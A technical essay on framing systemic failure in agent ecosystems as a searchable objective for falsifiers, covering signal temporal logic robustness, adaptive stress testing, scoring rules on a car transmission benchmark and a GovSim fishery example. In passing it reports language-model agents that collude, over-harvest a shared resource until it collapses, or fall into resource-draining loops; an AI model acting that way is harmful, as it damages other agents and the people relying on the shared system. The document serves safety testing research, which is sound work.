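# Specifying systemic failure as a searchable objective in agent ecosystems

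## What a falsifier needs from a description of collective failure

Falsification tests a system by searching for a run in which it fails. A program called a falsifier varies conditions in a simulator, such as the wind an aircraft meets or the delay on a network, until the system violates a requirement, which is a statement of what should hold in every run. Engineers built the method for cars, aircraft and other machines that software controls. The same search could in principle run on an agent ecosystem, which is a population of software agents that affect one another through messages, trades or shared resources. The hard part there is expressing failure as a number that the falsifier can lower. This is easy for a speed limit but takes some thought for a market that has stopped working.

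One example of collective failure is a pair of Amazon listings that the biologist Michael Eisen found in 2011 for *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print book on genetics. Both sellers were asking enormous sums, and a day later both prices were nearly $2.8 million, according to Techdirt's *The Infinite Loop Of Algorithmic Pricing On Amazon*. Both sellers apparently used pricing programs. According to The Scholarly Kitchen (2011), a seller named profnath set its price at 99.83% of the price of a seller named bordeebook, while bordeebook set its price at 127% of profnath's. Slightly undercutting a rival and charging a premium are both ordinary retail practices. But 0.9983 × 1.27 is about 1.268, so the price rose by about 27% each time both programs updated. It reached $23,698,655.93 on April 18, when profnath noticed.

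If bordeebook's price had stayed fixed, profnath's program would have settled a fraction of a percent below it. The prices kept rising only because the two programs reacted to each other, and that dependence makes the failure collective. *Beyond Single-Agent Safety* (Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues, 2025) defines an emergent systemic risk as a collective property that evaluations of single models cannot reveal, that arises from the structure and dynamics of interaction, and that reduces the safety, reliability or accountability of the whole system. The last condition excludes behavior that is merely odd. Agents that drift into a private jargon, for example, have failed only if the jargon makes the system less safe, reliable or accountable.

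An experimenter can check whether a failure depends on interaction between agents. In *SoK*, a review of 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) propose removing the interaction and seeing whether the failure remains. If it persists largely unchanged, the system inherited it from an agent. If it shrinks, interaction was amplifying it, and if it vanishes, the combination produced it, as with the booksellers. The test doesn't work for some failures, such as collusion, which has no meaning once the relation between the agents is gone. For these, the experimenter needs a comparison that keeps the relation and changes something else.

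Testing agents one at a time cannot establish whether they are safe together. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) defines a system as unsafe when some agent, at some step, requests a program from a designated dangerous set, and constructs pairs of agents that are safe on every input alone but unsafe together. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports experiments in which language-model agents, under scarce shared resources or repeated interaction, reach equilibria that suit each individual, or a coalition, but harm the system. Because such failures also take time to develop, *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends assembling all the agents in a controlled environment, in their deployment configuration, and letting them interact over many rounds. A falsifier automates the choice of what happens to the agents in those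 rounds.

### The search loop

A toy simulator of the two booksellers uses the two percentages from the Amazon case, and everything else in it is invented for illustration. The lowest price starts at $40, each step multiplies it by 1.268, and at some step a person notices and resets it to $45. The requirement is that the lowest price never exceeds $100.

The falsifier begins by choosing disturbances. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) uses the word for any random variable that can influence the environment, such as wind direction or pedestrian movements. In an agent ecosystem, a disturbance might be a price shock, a message delay or the share of harmful agents. The toy example has a single disturbance, the step at which the person looks. If the falsifier picks step 2, the simulator runs and produces a trace, the record of measured quantities over the run, which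 here is $40, $51, $45. The climb would start again from $45 if the run went on, but for simplicity each run ends at the reset. A monitor compares the trace with the requirement and returns a score. If the score shows a violation, the search stops and outputs the disturbances as a counterexample. Otherwise the falsifier adds the result to its history, which it uses to choose the next disturbances. *ARCH-COMP 2025* (Khandait, 2025), a report on an annual competition between falsification tools, describes the typical entrant as a tool that searches over starting configurations and time-varying inputs, measures how close each one comes to a violation, and stops when it finds one.

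A study that runs a fixed grid of conditions follows every step of this loop except the last, because its scores do not influence which condition it runs next. Those scores may be just as informative to a reader.

Suppose now that the monitor returned only "holds" or "violated". Runs in which the person looks at step 2, 3 or 4 would all return "holds", with nothing to show which came closest to failure. A graded score would show this. The price peaks at $51, $64 and $82 in those runs, leaving margins of $49, $36 and $18 below the limit. Because the margin shrinks as the delay grows, the falsifier would try step 5 next, where the price peaks at $103 and the margin is −$3. This example is small enough to check every setting by hand, but real searches involve many disturbances at once. If one setting in a million leads to failure, random guessing needs about a million runs on average to find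 it, and each run may be a simulation that takes a lot of compute.

A falsifier can use more than the score to guide its search. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) has a language model propose the disturbances and gives it the names of the system's inputs and outputs, the output traces, and the moment in each run that determined the score. On 14 of 21 benchmark requirements, the tool needed fewer simulations on average than existing falsifiers. On six, it typically succeeded on the first simulation, before there was any score to learn from. A language model presumably has a fair idea of how to make a car go too fast, but it is less clear that it could guess what share of selfish agents would make a population fail.

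A graded score also does not guarantee that a search will find a violation. The tests in *Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic* (2026) used requirements on which simulated annealing, a standard search method, found a violation between 55% and 90% of the time and otherwise missed one that existed. Lee and colleagues note that falsification, unlike exhaustive verification, generally cannot prove that no failures exist.

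### Signal temporal logic and robustness

A requirement like "the price never exceeds $100" is simple enough to score by subtraction. Requirements about order and delay, such as "after a shock, the price returns to normal within ten steps", need a more systematic scoring method. Most falsification tools take that method from signal temporal logic (STL), a formal language for requirements on quantities that change over time.

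The smallest STL formula is a predicate, an inequality on measured quantities at one moment. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues write it as h(x(t)) ≥ 0, where x(t) is the vector of measured quantities at time t and h is any function of them. For the price limit, h is 100 minus the price. Larger formulas combine predicates with "not", "and" and "or", and with three operators over a window from a to b time steps ahead. "Always" requires a formula to hold throughout the window, and "eventually" requires it to hold at least once. "A until B" requires B to hold at some moment in the window and A to hold from now up to that moment. The basic grammar needs only predicates, "not", "and" and "until", because the other operators can be defined from those.

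Robustness is a number computed from a trace and an STL formula. It is positive when the requirement holds and negative when it fails, and its size is the margin. The standard rules build it from the inside of the formula outwards:

| Formula | Robustness at time t |
|---|---|
| predicate h(x(t)) ≥ 0 | the value h(x(t)) |
| not A | minus the robustness of A |
| A and B | the smaller of the two values |
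| A or B | the larger of the two values |
| always A, over a window | the smallest value of A in the window |
| eventually A, over a window | the largest value of A in the window |
| A until B, over a window | for each moment in the window, take the smaller of B's value there and A's lowest value from t up to there; then take the largest result |

"Always" takes the minimum because one bad moment breaks the requirement, while "eventually" takes the maximum because one good moment meets it.

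We can try the rules on the five-step trace from the run in which the person looks at step 4. The rows below the price show the margins for three different limits.

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest price ($) | 40 | 51 | 64 | 82 | 45 |
| 100 − price | 60 | 49 | 36 | 18 | 55 |
| 75 − price | 35 | 24 | 11 | −7 | 30 |
| 50 − price | 10 | −1 | −14 | −32 | 5 |

"Always, from step 0 to step 4, the price is at most 100" has the value 18, the smallest number in its row. "Eventually, between steps 2 and 4, the price is at most 50" has the value 5, the largest of −14, −32 and 5. Joining the two with "and" gives the smaller value, 5, and joining them with "or" gives the larger, 18.

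To illustrate "until", suppose the price must stay at or below 75 until it returns to 50 or below, sometime between steps 2 and 4. The result at each step is the smaller of two values, the margin for the return to 50 and the lowest margin under 75 so far. At step 2 these are −14 and 11, so the result is −14. At step 3 they are −32 and −7, so the result is −32. At step 4 the price has returned, with a margin of 5, but the lowest margin under 75 is still −7, so the result is −7. The largest of the three results is −7, so the requirement fails by seven dollars, the amount by which the price exceeded 75 at step 3.

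A formula turns falsification into an optimisation problem, in which the falsifier searches for the disturbances whose trace has the lowest robustness and stops if the robustness drops below zero. The nested minima and maxima in the robustness score give it kinks and local low points, so falsifiers generally use derivative-free search methods. The minima and maxima also make the score depend on one moment of the trace at a time, which can mislead a search.

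### Likely failures and the miss distance

In adaptive stress testing, Lee and colleagues look for the most likely failure, whereas robustness-based falsifiers look for the run with the lowest score. They argue that in many domains failures can almost always be reached. An oncoming car, for example, can swerve into the lane at the last moment and cause a collision that no driver could avoid, and an engineer learns little from a test that finds it. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) treats finding a failure, finding the most likely failure and estimating the probability of failure as three separate tasks.

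The user supplies a set of failure states, E, and a probability model p(x | s) for each disturbance x when the simulator is in state s. The goal is to maximise the product of these probabilities over the whole run, on the condition that the run ends in E. Lee and colleagues give this problem to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from repeated trials which choices bring the most reward. The program picks a disturbance at each step and receives:

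- log p(x | s) at every step before the run ends
- a constant that is zero or greater, if the run ends in a failure state
- −d, if the run ends without a failure, where d is the miss distance

Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so among runs that fail, the most likely one has the highest total. Two disturbances with probability 0.1 each give a total of −4.6, while one of 0.5 followed by one of 0.001 gives −7.6. The gap between the constant and −d must be large enough that the program puts finding a failure ahead of maximizing likelihood.

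The miss distance is a measure, chosen by the user, of how close a run came to failing. It plays the same role as positive robustness in the other formulation, and the toy's margin of 18 dollars could serve as one. Without a miss distance, the user can apply a large fixed penalty, but every harmless run then receives the same penalty at its end, which gives the search something like a yes/no verdict. Lee and colleagues write that an appropriate miss distance can greatly speed up the search.

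*The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2020) gives three examples. In one, a car with imperfect sensors approaches a crosswalk. The miss distance is the distance between the car and the pedestrian at the end of the run, which leads the search to steer the pedestrian towards the car early on. In another, a controller balances a pole on a moving cart, and the measure is how far the final state is from the failure states. The third concerns aircraft that pass within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally of each other, and its formulation uses no such measure.

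In the crosswalk and cart examples, geometry provides a measure of distance to failure. Collective failures have no obvious equivalent. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes language-model agents, deployed with access to email, Discord and a file system, that fell into conversational loops and used up resources. The failure is that the exchange does not end, but a finite simulation can only show that it has not ended yet. A loop and a long, useful discussion may also have the same message count. Someone has to choose a proxy, such as messages per completed task, and the search will then find whatever makes that proxy worse.

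A plausible measure can also be undefined for the runs a falsifier most needs to rank. Bisconti and colleagues propose several indicators of collective trouble but have not yet tested them. One is the time an error takes to reach half the agents. That time is undefined both for a run where the error dies out after reaching a tenth of the agents and for one where it reaches 45%, so the indicator cannot rank the two, although the second is surely nearer to an outbreak. Another proposed indicator, the share of agents that adopt a risky behaviour, can rank such runs. It provides a usable miss distance, at least if the share rises gradually. If the population barely changes until some tipping point and then switches all at once, the share would be flat for most of the search.

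The standard reward also does not distinguish degrees of failure, which matters for collective failures. A search gets the same reward for failure whether it finds a market halt that lasts a minute or one that lasts a week, and beyond that, the reward depends only on likelihood. Moss, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems*, changed the reward so that it also reflects severity once a failure has occurred. They caution that their version may not suit every problem.

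### Five decisions

Both formulations leave the description of failure to the user. Delegating that job to a language model is risky on present evidence. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a review of 38 studies, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) call specification the bottleneck. On one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of machine translations from plain language into a formal planning language had the right meaning. That figure comes from a single benchmark and a formal language other than STL, so it may not carry over. Whether a person or a model writes it, a specification of collective failure has to settle which quantity to measure, over whom, against what threshold, in what time window, and compared with what. The booksellers example shows how much each of these choices matters.

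The toy example measures price. If it had measured copies sold per month, the price spiral might not have shown up, because an out-of-print book on fly genetics rarely sells at any price.

The toy example also uses the lowest price across all sellers. If a third seller always asks $60, the lowest price can never exceed $60, so it would not count as a failure even if the other two programs raised their prices into the millions. That may be right if the concern is that nobody can afford the book. But if the concern is that automated prices no longer reflect the book's value, the requirement should apply to each seller's price or to the average.

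Changing the threshold can turn the same trace from a success into a failure. In the five-step run, a limit of $100 leaves a margin of 18, and a limit of $75 gives −7. The threshold also determines where the search ends. A falsifier that stops at the first violation of the $75 limit returns a run that peaks at $82, without finding the run that reaches $23 million.

With the limit at $75 and a window that closes at step 2, the trace passes with 11 to spare, because the violation comes at step 3. Collective failures tend to take time to build, so a short window makes a clean result more likely. The choice of operator also matters. "Always at most 75" counts even a brief spike as a failure, while "eventually back to 50" fails only runs that do not recover.

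The last decision is which baseline to use. A fixed limit of $100 is absolute, so a falsifier might violate it by raising the starting price, which has nothing to do with interaction. The alternative is to run the simulator again with bordeebook's price frozen. The lowest price then stays at $40, and the $42 difference at step 3 is what the interaction added. Lee and colleagues used this principle in a search method they call differential adaptive stress testing. It runs two simulators in parallel and looks for the most likely run in which the system under test fails and a baseline system does not. They used it to compare a new aircraft collision-avoidance system with its predecessor.

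For groups of agents, the baseline can be a different way of organising the same work. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026) gave simulated users everyday tasks that involved a shared resource, such as a compute budget or the money for a group food order. They compared groups in which each user had a separate agent with groups in which one agent served everyone. Results were worse with separate agents in all four environments, across models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba. The comparison isolates the effect of dividing the work among agents. It does not establish that the divided groups did badly by any absolute standard, so a specification meant to detect absolute failure would need a threshold as well as a baseline.

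## A car transmission benchmark: how the scoring rule steers the search

The automatic transmission benchmark is a simulated car that researchers have used since the mid-2010s to compare falsifiers. It contains no population of agents, but it is useful here because several groups have varied the scoring rule in searches on it without changing the car. Their results show how the scoring rule affects a search.

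The simulator takes throttle and brake settings and returns the vehicle speed, the engine speed in revolutions per minute (rpm) and the gear. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues have the falsifier pick seven throttle values and three brake values, spread evenly over 50 seconds, and the simulator interpolates between them. One of the simplest requirements is that the vehicle speed stays at or below 120 for the first 20 seconds, written in STL as always[0,20] (speed ≤ 120). Full throttle at the first three settings and none afterwards takes the car to 119.6 in that time, a robustness score of about 0.4. Full throttle throughout takes it to 120.2, a score of about −0.2. More throttle lowers the score, so a search that minimizes the score finds the violation.

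### The scale problem

Trouble starts when a requirement covers two variables. Mehdipour, Vasile and Belta (2019), in *Average-based Robustness for Continuous-Time Signal Temporal Logic*, require that for 30 seconds the engine speed stays at or below 4000 rpm and the vehicle speed at or below 100:

always[0,30] (rpm ≤ 4000) and always[0,30] (speed ≤ 100)

The standard rules score "and" by the smaller margin. The table applies them to four moments, with numbers invented for illustration.

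| Engine speed | Vehicle speed | 4000 − rpm | 100 − speed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3000 | 60 | 1000 | 40 | 40 |
| 3900 | 60 | 100 | 40 | 40 |
| 4500 | 60 | −500 | 40 | −500 |
| 4500 | 110 | −500 | −10 | −500 |

The score stays at 40 between the top two rows, even though the engine comes much closer to its limit. It also stays at −500 between the bottom two rows, even though the car now breaks its speed limit as well. This is called masking: one part of a combined score hides changes in the others. Mehdipour and colleagues saw it in their own search, where the standard score led to a run in which the car exceeded its speed limit after 20 seconds but only the engine speed affected the score.

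The standard rules score an "or" by its larger margin, so the variable with the larger numbers tends to determine the score. *Multi-Armed Bandits for Boolean Connectives in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)* (Zhang, Hasuo and Arcaini, 2019) gives the example always[0,30] (rpm > 4000 → speed > 20), which requires the speed to be above 20 whenever the engine exceeds 4000 rpm. This requirement is scored as an "or" because "if A then B" means "not A, or B". At 3000 rpm and a speed of 30, the margins are 1000 and 10, so the score is 1000, and it is still 1000 if the car slows to 21. Measuring the engine in revolutions per hour would multiply its margin by 60 and make the imbalance worse, even though the car would be the same. Zhang and colleagues call this dependence on units the scale problem. It is hard to avoid because most industrial requirements have the "if A then B" form.

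### Rescaling, and searching on one part at a time

The obvious fix is to normalize the variables by dividing each one by its range, so that all the margins are similar in size. But the tester has to know the ranges in advance, and even then normalization can make the search worse.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on the requirement that a car's speed stay below a limit and its engine below 4780 rpm for 30 seconds. They used five versions, with speed limits from 133 to 137. They then multiplied both the speed and its limit by a constant, which changes the numbers in the score but not the difficulty of the task. For each version, they ran 30 trials with Breach, an established falsifier that uses the standard score, and 30 with their own method. The table shows the average number of successful trials out of 30.

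| Speed multiplied by | Standard score | Bandit method |
|---|---|---|
| 1/100 | 29.6 | 29.4 |
| 1 | 11.2 | 28.0 |
| 10 | 0.4 | 27.6 |
| 1000 | 0.2 | 28.0 |

Multiplying speed by ten puts the two variables on a comparable scale, as normalization would, but the standard score then almost never works because the engine cannot reach 4780 rpm in this model. Zhang and colleagues saw the search trying to break the engine limit anyway. When speed is scaled by 1/100, its margin is tiny and nearly always the smaller of the two, so the search presumably followed the only variable that could fail. Masking helped in that case only because it happened to hide the engine margin, which was useless to the search.

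The method in the right-hand column works on one part of the formula at a time instead of combining them. It borrows from the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler faces a row of slot machines with unknown payouts and has to divide the plays between the best machine so far and machines that might turn out better. The method treats each part of the formula as a machine. In every round, the program picks one part, proposes new inputs to lower only that part's score, and runs the simulator. The part's reward is the fraction by which its score has fallen from its highest value. A drop in speed margin from 40 to 20 gives a reward of 0.5, as does a drop from 400 to 200. The program favours parts with high rewards but adds a bonus for parts it has rarely tried.

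This is enough for "and", where breaking either part breaks the whole. For "or", both parts must fail at the same moment, so the program scores one part only over the moments when the other already fails. If the search can't easily make each part fail separately, there may be no such moments for the method to score.

Zhang and colleagues report run times instead of simulation counts. With the speed unscaled, an average trial took 423 seconds with the standard score and 115 with the bandit method. The benefit was much smaller on a model of fuel control, where average successes rose only from 14.4 to 16.4 out of 30. The method handles only formulas with two parts. ForeSee, a more recent tool described by Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues, handles larger formulas by choosing which parts to score numerically and reducing the rest to yes or no.

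### Averaging

Masking also happens over time, because the score for "always" depends only on the instant with the smallest margin. *Enhancing Temporal Logic Falsification with Specification Transformation and Valued Booleans* (Eddeland, Smallbone and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with two traces. In the first, the margin stays at 3 except for a dip to 1 at 48 seconds. The second has the same dip and another at 20 seconds. The standard score is 1 for both, although the car in the second trace nearly failed twice.

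The repair that Mehdipour and colleagues propose is to average over parts and over time. They first scale every variable to between −1 and 1. If all m parts of an "and" hold, with margins η₁ to ηₘ, the score is a geometric mean:

((1 + η₁) × … × (1 + ηₘ))^(1/m) − 1

If any part fails, the score is the ordinary average of the margins, counting parts that hold as zero. "Always" works the same way, with integrals over time in place of products and sums. "Or" and "eventually" mirror these rules. The sign of the score keeps its usual meaning.

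Suppose two parts hold with margins of 0.5 and 0.1. The standard score is 0.1 and the averaged score is about 0.28. If the larger margin falls to 0.3, the standard score stays at 0.1, while the averaged score drops to about 0.20. After a violation, with margins of −0.2 and 0.5, the averaged score is −0.1, and it falls to −0.2 if the second margin also falls to −0.2. A search that continues past the first violation can therefore lower the score further by breaking both limits.

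Mehdipour and colleagues tried this on the transmission with their two-limit requirement. The search controlled only the throttle, through six values held for five seconds each. It took 56 evaluations on average to find a first violation, compared with 35 for the standard score, and 138 to reach its lowest score, compared with 107. But it found a more severe violation, measured by how long and how far both variables exceeded their limits. The paper reports no success rates, so the experiment doesn't show whether averaging finds violations more reliably. Averaging makes more sense for finding out how bad a failure can get than for finding any counterexample quickly.

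### Early and late violations

The standard score measures how far a variable is from its limit, but not timing. Akazaki and Hasuo (2015), in *Time Robustness in MTL and Expressivity in Hybrid System Falsification*, use the example of an airbag that must operate within 10 milliseconds of heavy braking. An airbag that opens after 1 millisecond and one that opens after 9.99 both meet the requirement and get the same standard score. Time robustness instead measures the margin in time, such as how long before the deadline the required event occurs.

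Akazaki and Hasuo combine the two kinds of margin in averaged temporal operators. Their "averaged eventually" operator takes the best value reached so far at each moment up to the deadline, then averages these values over the window. If the signal is −1 before the airbag opens and 1 afterwards, the positive score is 0.9 for the fast airbag and 0.001 for the slow one. Akazaki and Hasuo total positive and negative amounts separately, because otherwise they could cancel and give a positive score to a run that fails.

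The benefit is greatest for requirements about gears. The car is either in fourth gear or not, so the standard score takes only two values and can't guide a search towards a violation. For example, one requirement is that the car does not enter fourth gear in the first four seconds, always[0,4] not (gear = 4). Akazaki and Hasuo add a preference that it also stays out of fourth gear for as long as possible, up to ten seconds. A run that reaches fourth gear after six seconds then scores lower than one that reaches it after nine, so the search can move towards runs that reach it within four seconds.

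They compared the original and the averaged formulas with up to 1,000 simulations per trial. The averages below include the trials that failed.

| What the falsifier had to achieve | Successes, standard | Successes, averaged | Simulations, standard | Simulations, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth gear within 4 s | 0 of 20 | 17 of 20 | 1000 | 570 |
| Fourth gear within 5 s | 18 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 449 | 108 |
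| Engine below 2000 rpm for 40 s | 32 of 100 | 81 of 100 | 834 | 540 |
| Engine below 2000 rpm for 20 s | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 129 | 124 |
| A gear change within 2 s of the last one | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 27 | 43 |
| Speed above 85 within 10 s, engine below 4500 rpm | 12 of 20 | 12 of 20 | 715 | 767 |

Averaging made a large difference on the harder gear and engine tasks, but little or none on the easy ones and none on the last task, which was also hard. It adds little computation, since scoring time still grows in proportion to the trace's length as long as the formula does not nest one averaged operator inside another. The main drawback is that someone has to decide how far past the deadline the preference should extend. These results are from 2015 and are better evidence about the scores than about what falsifiers can do today.

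### Adding margins together

Eddeland and colleagues tested a different combination rule on the same car. Their rule uses "valued Booleans", each of which pairs a truth value with a margin that is never negative. If A and B both hold, with margins x and y, then "A and B" holds with margin 1/(1/x + 1/y), the formula for two electrical resistors in parallel. If both fail, the margin is x + y. If only one fails, the result takes the margin of the one that failed. "Always" applies the same rule across all time steps, with a correction for the length of a step.

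With margins of 1000 and 40, as in the first row of the masking example, the additive score is about 38.5. If the engine margin falls to 500, the additive score drops to about 37.0, while the standard score stays at 40. The additive rule therefore reduces the scale problem but doesn't remove it, since halving the engine margin lowers the score by only 4%.

Eddeland and colleagues also included a baseline that many such comparisons leave out. It gives every run that meets the requirement a score of 100 and every other run −100, so a search that uses it amounts to random testing. The success counts never exceed 20, which suggests 20 attempts per setting, each with at most 1,000 simulations.

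| Requirement | Standard | Additive | Yes/no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engine reaches 2000 rpm within 40 s | 14 | 20 | 0 |
| Engine stays below a limit while in fourth gear with the throttle between 45 and 50 (harder setting) | 0 | 19 | 0 |
| Gear stays the same for 1 s after a shift | 12 | 4 | 13 |

The additive score did far better on the second requirement and far worse on the third, where no method beat random testing. Eddeland and colleagues conclude that the best scoring rule depends on both the requirement and the system, which makes it very hard to choose one in advance for a simulator whose workings are unknown.

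They also built a small system in which every graded score misleads the search. The system has two inputs between 0 and 1, and its output must never become negative. The output is negative only if both inputs exceed a threshold. Everywhere else it grows with the inputs, so the score improves as the inputs approach the failure and then drops sharply. With the threshold at 0.9, the search succeeded 3 times with the standard score, 3 times with the additive score and 20 times with the yes/no score. A population that looks healthier right up to a tipping point would pose the same problem.

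### The benchmark in 2025 and 2026

Falsifiers have improved a lot since those experiments. The annual ARCH-COMP competition gives each tool ten runs per requirement and up to 1,500 simulations per run. In the 2025 edition, the latest available when Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues wrote in 2026, a tool called FReaK had the best result on all ten transmission requirements they list. It succeeded in every run and needed fewer than nine simulations on average for each requirement. FReaK learns a simplified model of the simulator from its runs and uses that model to calculate which inputs should give the lowest robustness.

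Their own language-model falsifier, running on gpt-5-mini, beat FReaK on six of these requirements, tied on one and lost on three, with a budget of only 100 simulations per run. The table gives the average number of simulations in successful runs.

| Requirement | FReaK | Language model | Random sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed at most 120 for 20 s | 4.8 | 1.0 | no success in 10 runs |
| If the engine stays at or below 3000 rpm for 30 s, speed stays at or below 35 for the first 4 s | 7.4 | 3.3 | 74.4 |
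| Gear requirement AT53 | 1.1 | 2.3 | 18.6 |
| Gear requirement AT51 | 8.7 | no success in 10 runs | 923 (1 success) |
| Gear requirement AT54 | 2.4 | no success in 10 runs | 932 (3 successes) |

The second row is the kind of requirement that causes masking, with engine speed on one side of the "if" and vehicle speed on the other. The language model did well on it with the standard score. A separate experiment suggests that this is because a search with direct access to the engine speed depends less on a score that may mask it. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues gave a smaller model, gpt-5-nano, increasing amounts of information about this requirement. With only numbered inputs and their scores, it succeeded in 7 of 10 runs, after 43 simulations on average. Adding the variable names and the formula improved this to 9 runs and 34 simulations. With the output traces as well, all 10 runs succeeded,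 after 15 simulations on average, and adding the moment that determined the score cut the average to 10.

The two failures on gear requirements have the same cause as the poor results of 2015. Gears change in jumps, so the robustness score stays at fixed values such as 0.5. FReaK still found violations of both requirements within a few simulations, so the flat score doesn't stop every method.

The language model is slow, taking about 82 seconds per step on this benchmark, and the whole evaluation cost around $100. Larger models with more reasoning generally did better, so newer models would probably improve on both speed and cost.

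### From one car to a population

The transmission has three outputs, whereas an agent ecosystem may output the wealth, workload and error rate of each of a thousand agents. If the requirement is that every agent's wealth stays above some floor, the standard score is the lowest wealth any agent reaches, minus the floor. A disturbance that impoverishes the other 999 agents does not change the score as long as none of them falls below that minimum. An average over agents would reflect the change, but it could hide the ruin of a small group.

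Normalization is harder for an agent ecosystem than for a car, whose speed has a physical maximum. A price range set for a $40 book would not have included $23 million. The bandit reward does not need a range, because it compares each part with that part's earlier values. A tester could give the program one option per aggregate metric, such as total wealth or completed work, instead of one per agent, but that would still usually mean more than the two parts that Zhang and colleagues tested.

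Some collective requirements are as abrupt as gear changes, such as the requirement that a system recover within 100 steps of a shock. Averaging the score for "eventually" would give the search a graded signal, since a run that recovers after 90 steps would score lower than one that recovers after 20.

Eddeland and colleagues point out that, with the additive score, a long stretch of high margins can outweigh one very low margin. This is a problem for long runs that a 30-second drive mostly avoids. In an invented example, population A has a margin of 3 at every step except for ten steps at 1. Population B has a margin of 6 except for ten steps at 0.1, so it comes much closer to failing. Over 100 steps, A scores 0.025 and B scores 0.009, and the search correctly favors B because its score is lower. Over 1,000 steps, A scores 0.0029 and B scores 0.0038, so the search favors A. Scoring shorter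 stretches of the run separately would prevent this reversal, but the tester would have to know roughly how long a collapse takes.

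## A shared fishery: specifying the collapse of a resource

GovSim, short for Governance of the Commons Simulation, is a simulator in which language-model agents harvest a shared resource. In its best-known version, five agents fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents privately choose how much to catch, the simulator makes the catches public, and the agents discuss them in ordinary language. The remaining fish then double, up to the limit of 100 tons. If the stock falls below 5 tons, nobody can catch anything for the rest of the run. A run lasts at most 12 months.

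Because the fish double, they can replace a catch of up to half the stock. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) calls this amount the sustainability threshold. For a full lake, it is 50 tons a month, or 10 tons per agent.

The simulator already has a numerical collapse rule, so a tester could simply require that the stock never falls below 5. This test correctly detects whether the lake's fish stock collapsed, but it is a poor score for a search.

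### Results from 2024 to 2026

Of the 13 models in Piatti and colleagues' main results, GPT-4o did best. It kept the resource from collapsing for all 12 months in 53.3% of its runs across the fishery and two mathematically equivalent scenarios, a pasture and a river. Eight models never sustained the resource for the full 12 months, and most of those used it up in the first month. In one experiment, a selfish newcomer joined four established agents after three months, which a falsifier would call a disturbance, and GPT-4o's survival rate fell to 33.3%. *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse* later reproduced the original claims about model scale.

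Those results are now out of date. Newer models often preserve the resource, but how often depends heavily on the rules. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) tests a variant with four agents and a pool of $120 that doubles each round. An ordinary agent can take up to $30 a round. In some games one agent is a "boss", who moves last and sees what the others took, or a "king", who has the same advantages and no limit on how much it can take. The table shows how many of five runs lasted all 12 rounds.

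| Model | Equal agents | With a boss | With a king |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| GPT-5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| o3 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| o4-mini | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The first column isn't directly comparable with the 2024 results, because agents in Borah's game also receive an equal share of whatever stays in the pool, which rewards restraint. The columns can be compared more directly with each other. GPT-5 went from perfect survival to an average of 3.8 rounds when one agent lost its limit. Leadership isn't always harmful, though. In *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (2026), groups that elected their policies had the best survival and welfare.

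Prompts matter about as much. In *Theory of Scene*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran the fishery with five copies of Qwen3.5-35B that could not communicate, changing only the instructions on how to reason. The lake survived for an average of 29% of the 12 months when the instructions told each agent to infer the others' intentions, and 99% with a different set of instructions. Yuan and colleagues suggest that an agent that expects the others to harvest takes this as a reason to harvest first.

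All of these experiments compared fixed conditions, and none used an optimizer to look for the conditions that cause collapse. One obstacle is compute. GovSim takes so much that Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, recommends a different simulator for follow-up work. A falsifier might search first with simpler agents, like those in *Kant-Q* (Bharadwaj, Gujar and Narahari, 2026), which puts up to 200 agents in the same fishery, each learning from a table of values instead of calling a language model. Any failures found would still need to be checked with the language-model agents.

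### A cliff and a plateau

Piatti and colleagues did not write their collapse rule in STL. A version invented for illustration is:

always[1,12] (stock after harvest ≥ 5)

The robustness score is the smallest stock left after any month's harvest, minus 5. If the agents together take 50 tons every month, each harvest leaves 50 tons, which double to 100 before the next, so the score is 45.

If the agents take 51 tons a month, the first harvest leaves 49 tons, which double to 98. The next four harvests leave 47, 43, 35 and 19. In month six the lake holds 38 tons, the agents want 51, and the stock drops to zero. The score is −5.

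One extra ton is enough because the shortfall doubles along with the fish. If the agents take 50 + d tons each month, where d is zero or more, the stock after the nth harvest is

50 − d × (2ⁿ − 1)

until the lake runs out. With d = 2 the lake collapses in month five, and with d = 10 in month three. Both runs also score −5, since a lake cannot hold less than nothing.

So the score drops abruptly between catches of 50 and 51 tons, with no intermediate values because GovSim works in whole units. The scores on the safe side give no warning of this drop. A catch of 40 tons scores 55 and a catch of 50 scores 45, a loss of one point per ton, and extending that line would suggest that the lake can tolerate a catch of 95. The score does fall as the catch approaches the threshold, so a falsifier that controlled the catch directly would soon find the collapse. But a falsifier would more likely control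 something indirect, such as the month in which a selfish newcomer arrives, and a score of 45 would make a population one ton from collapse look far from it.

Once the fishery has collapsed, the score stays at −5. This doesn't affect a search that stops at its first violation. But a search that continues, looking for the fastest collapse or the smallest disturbance that causes one, gets the same score whether the fishery collapses in month three or month six.

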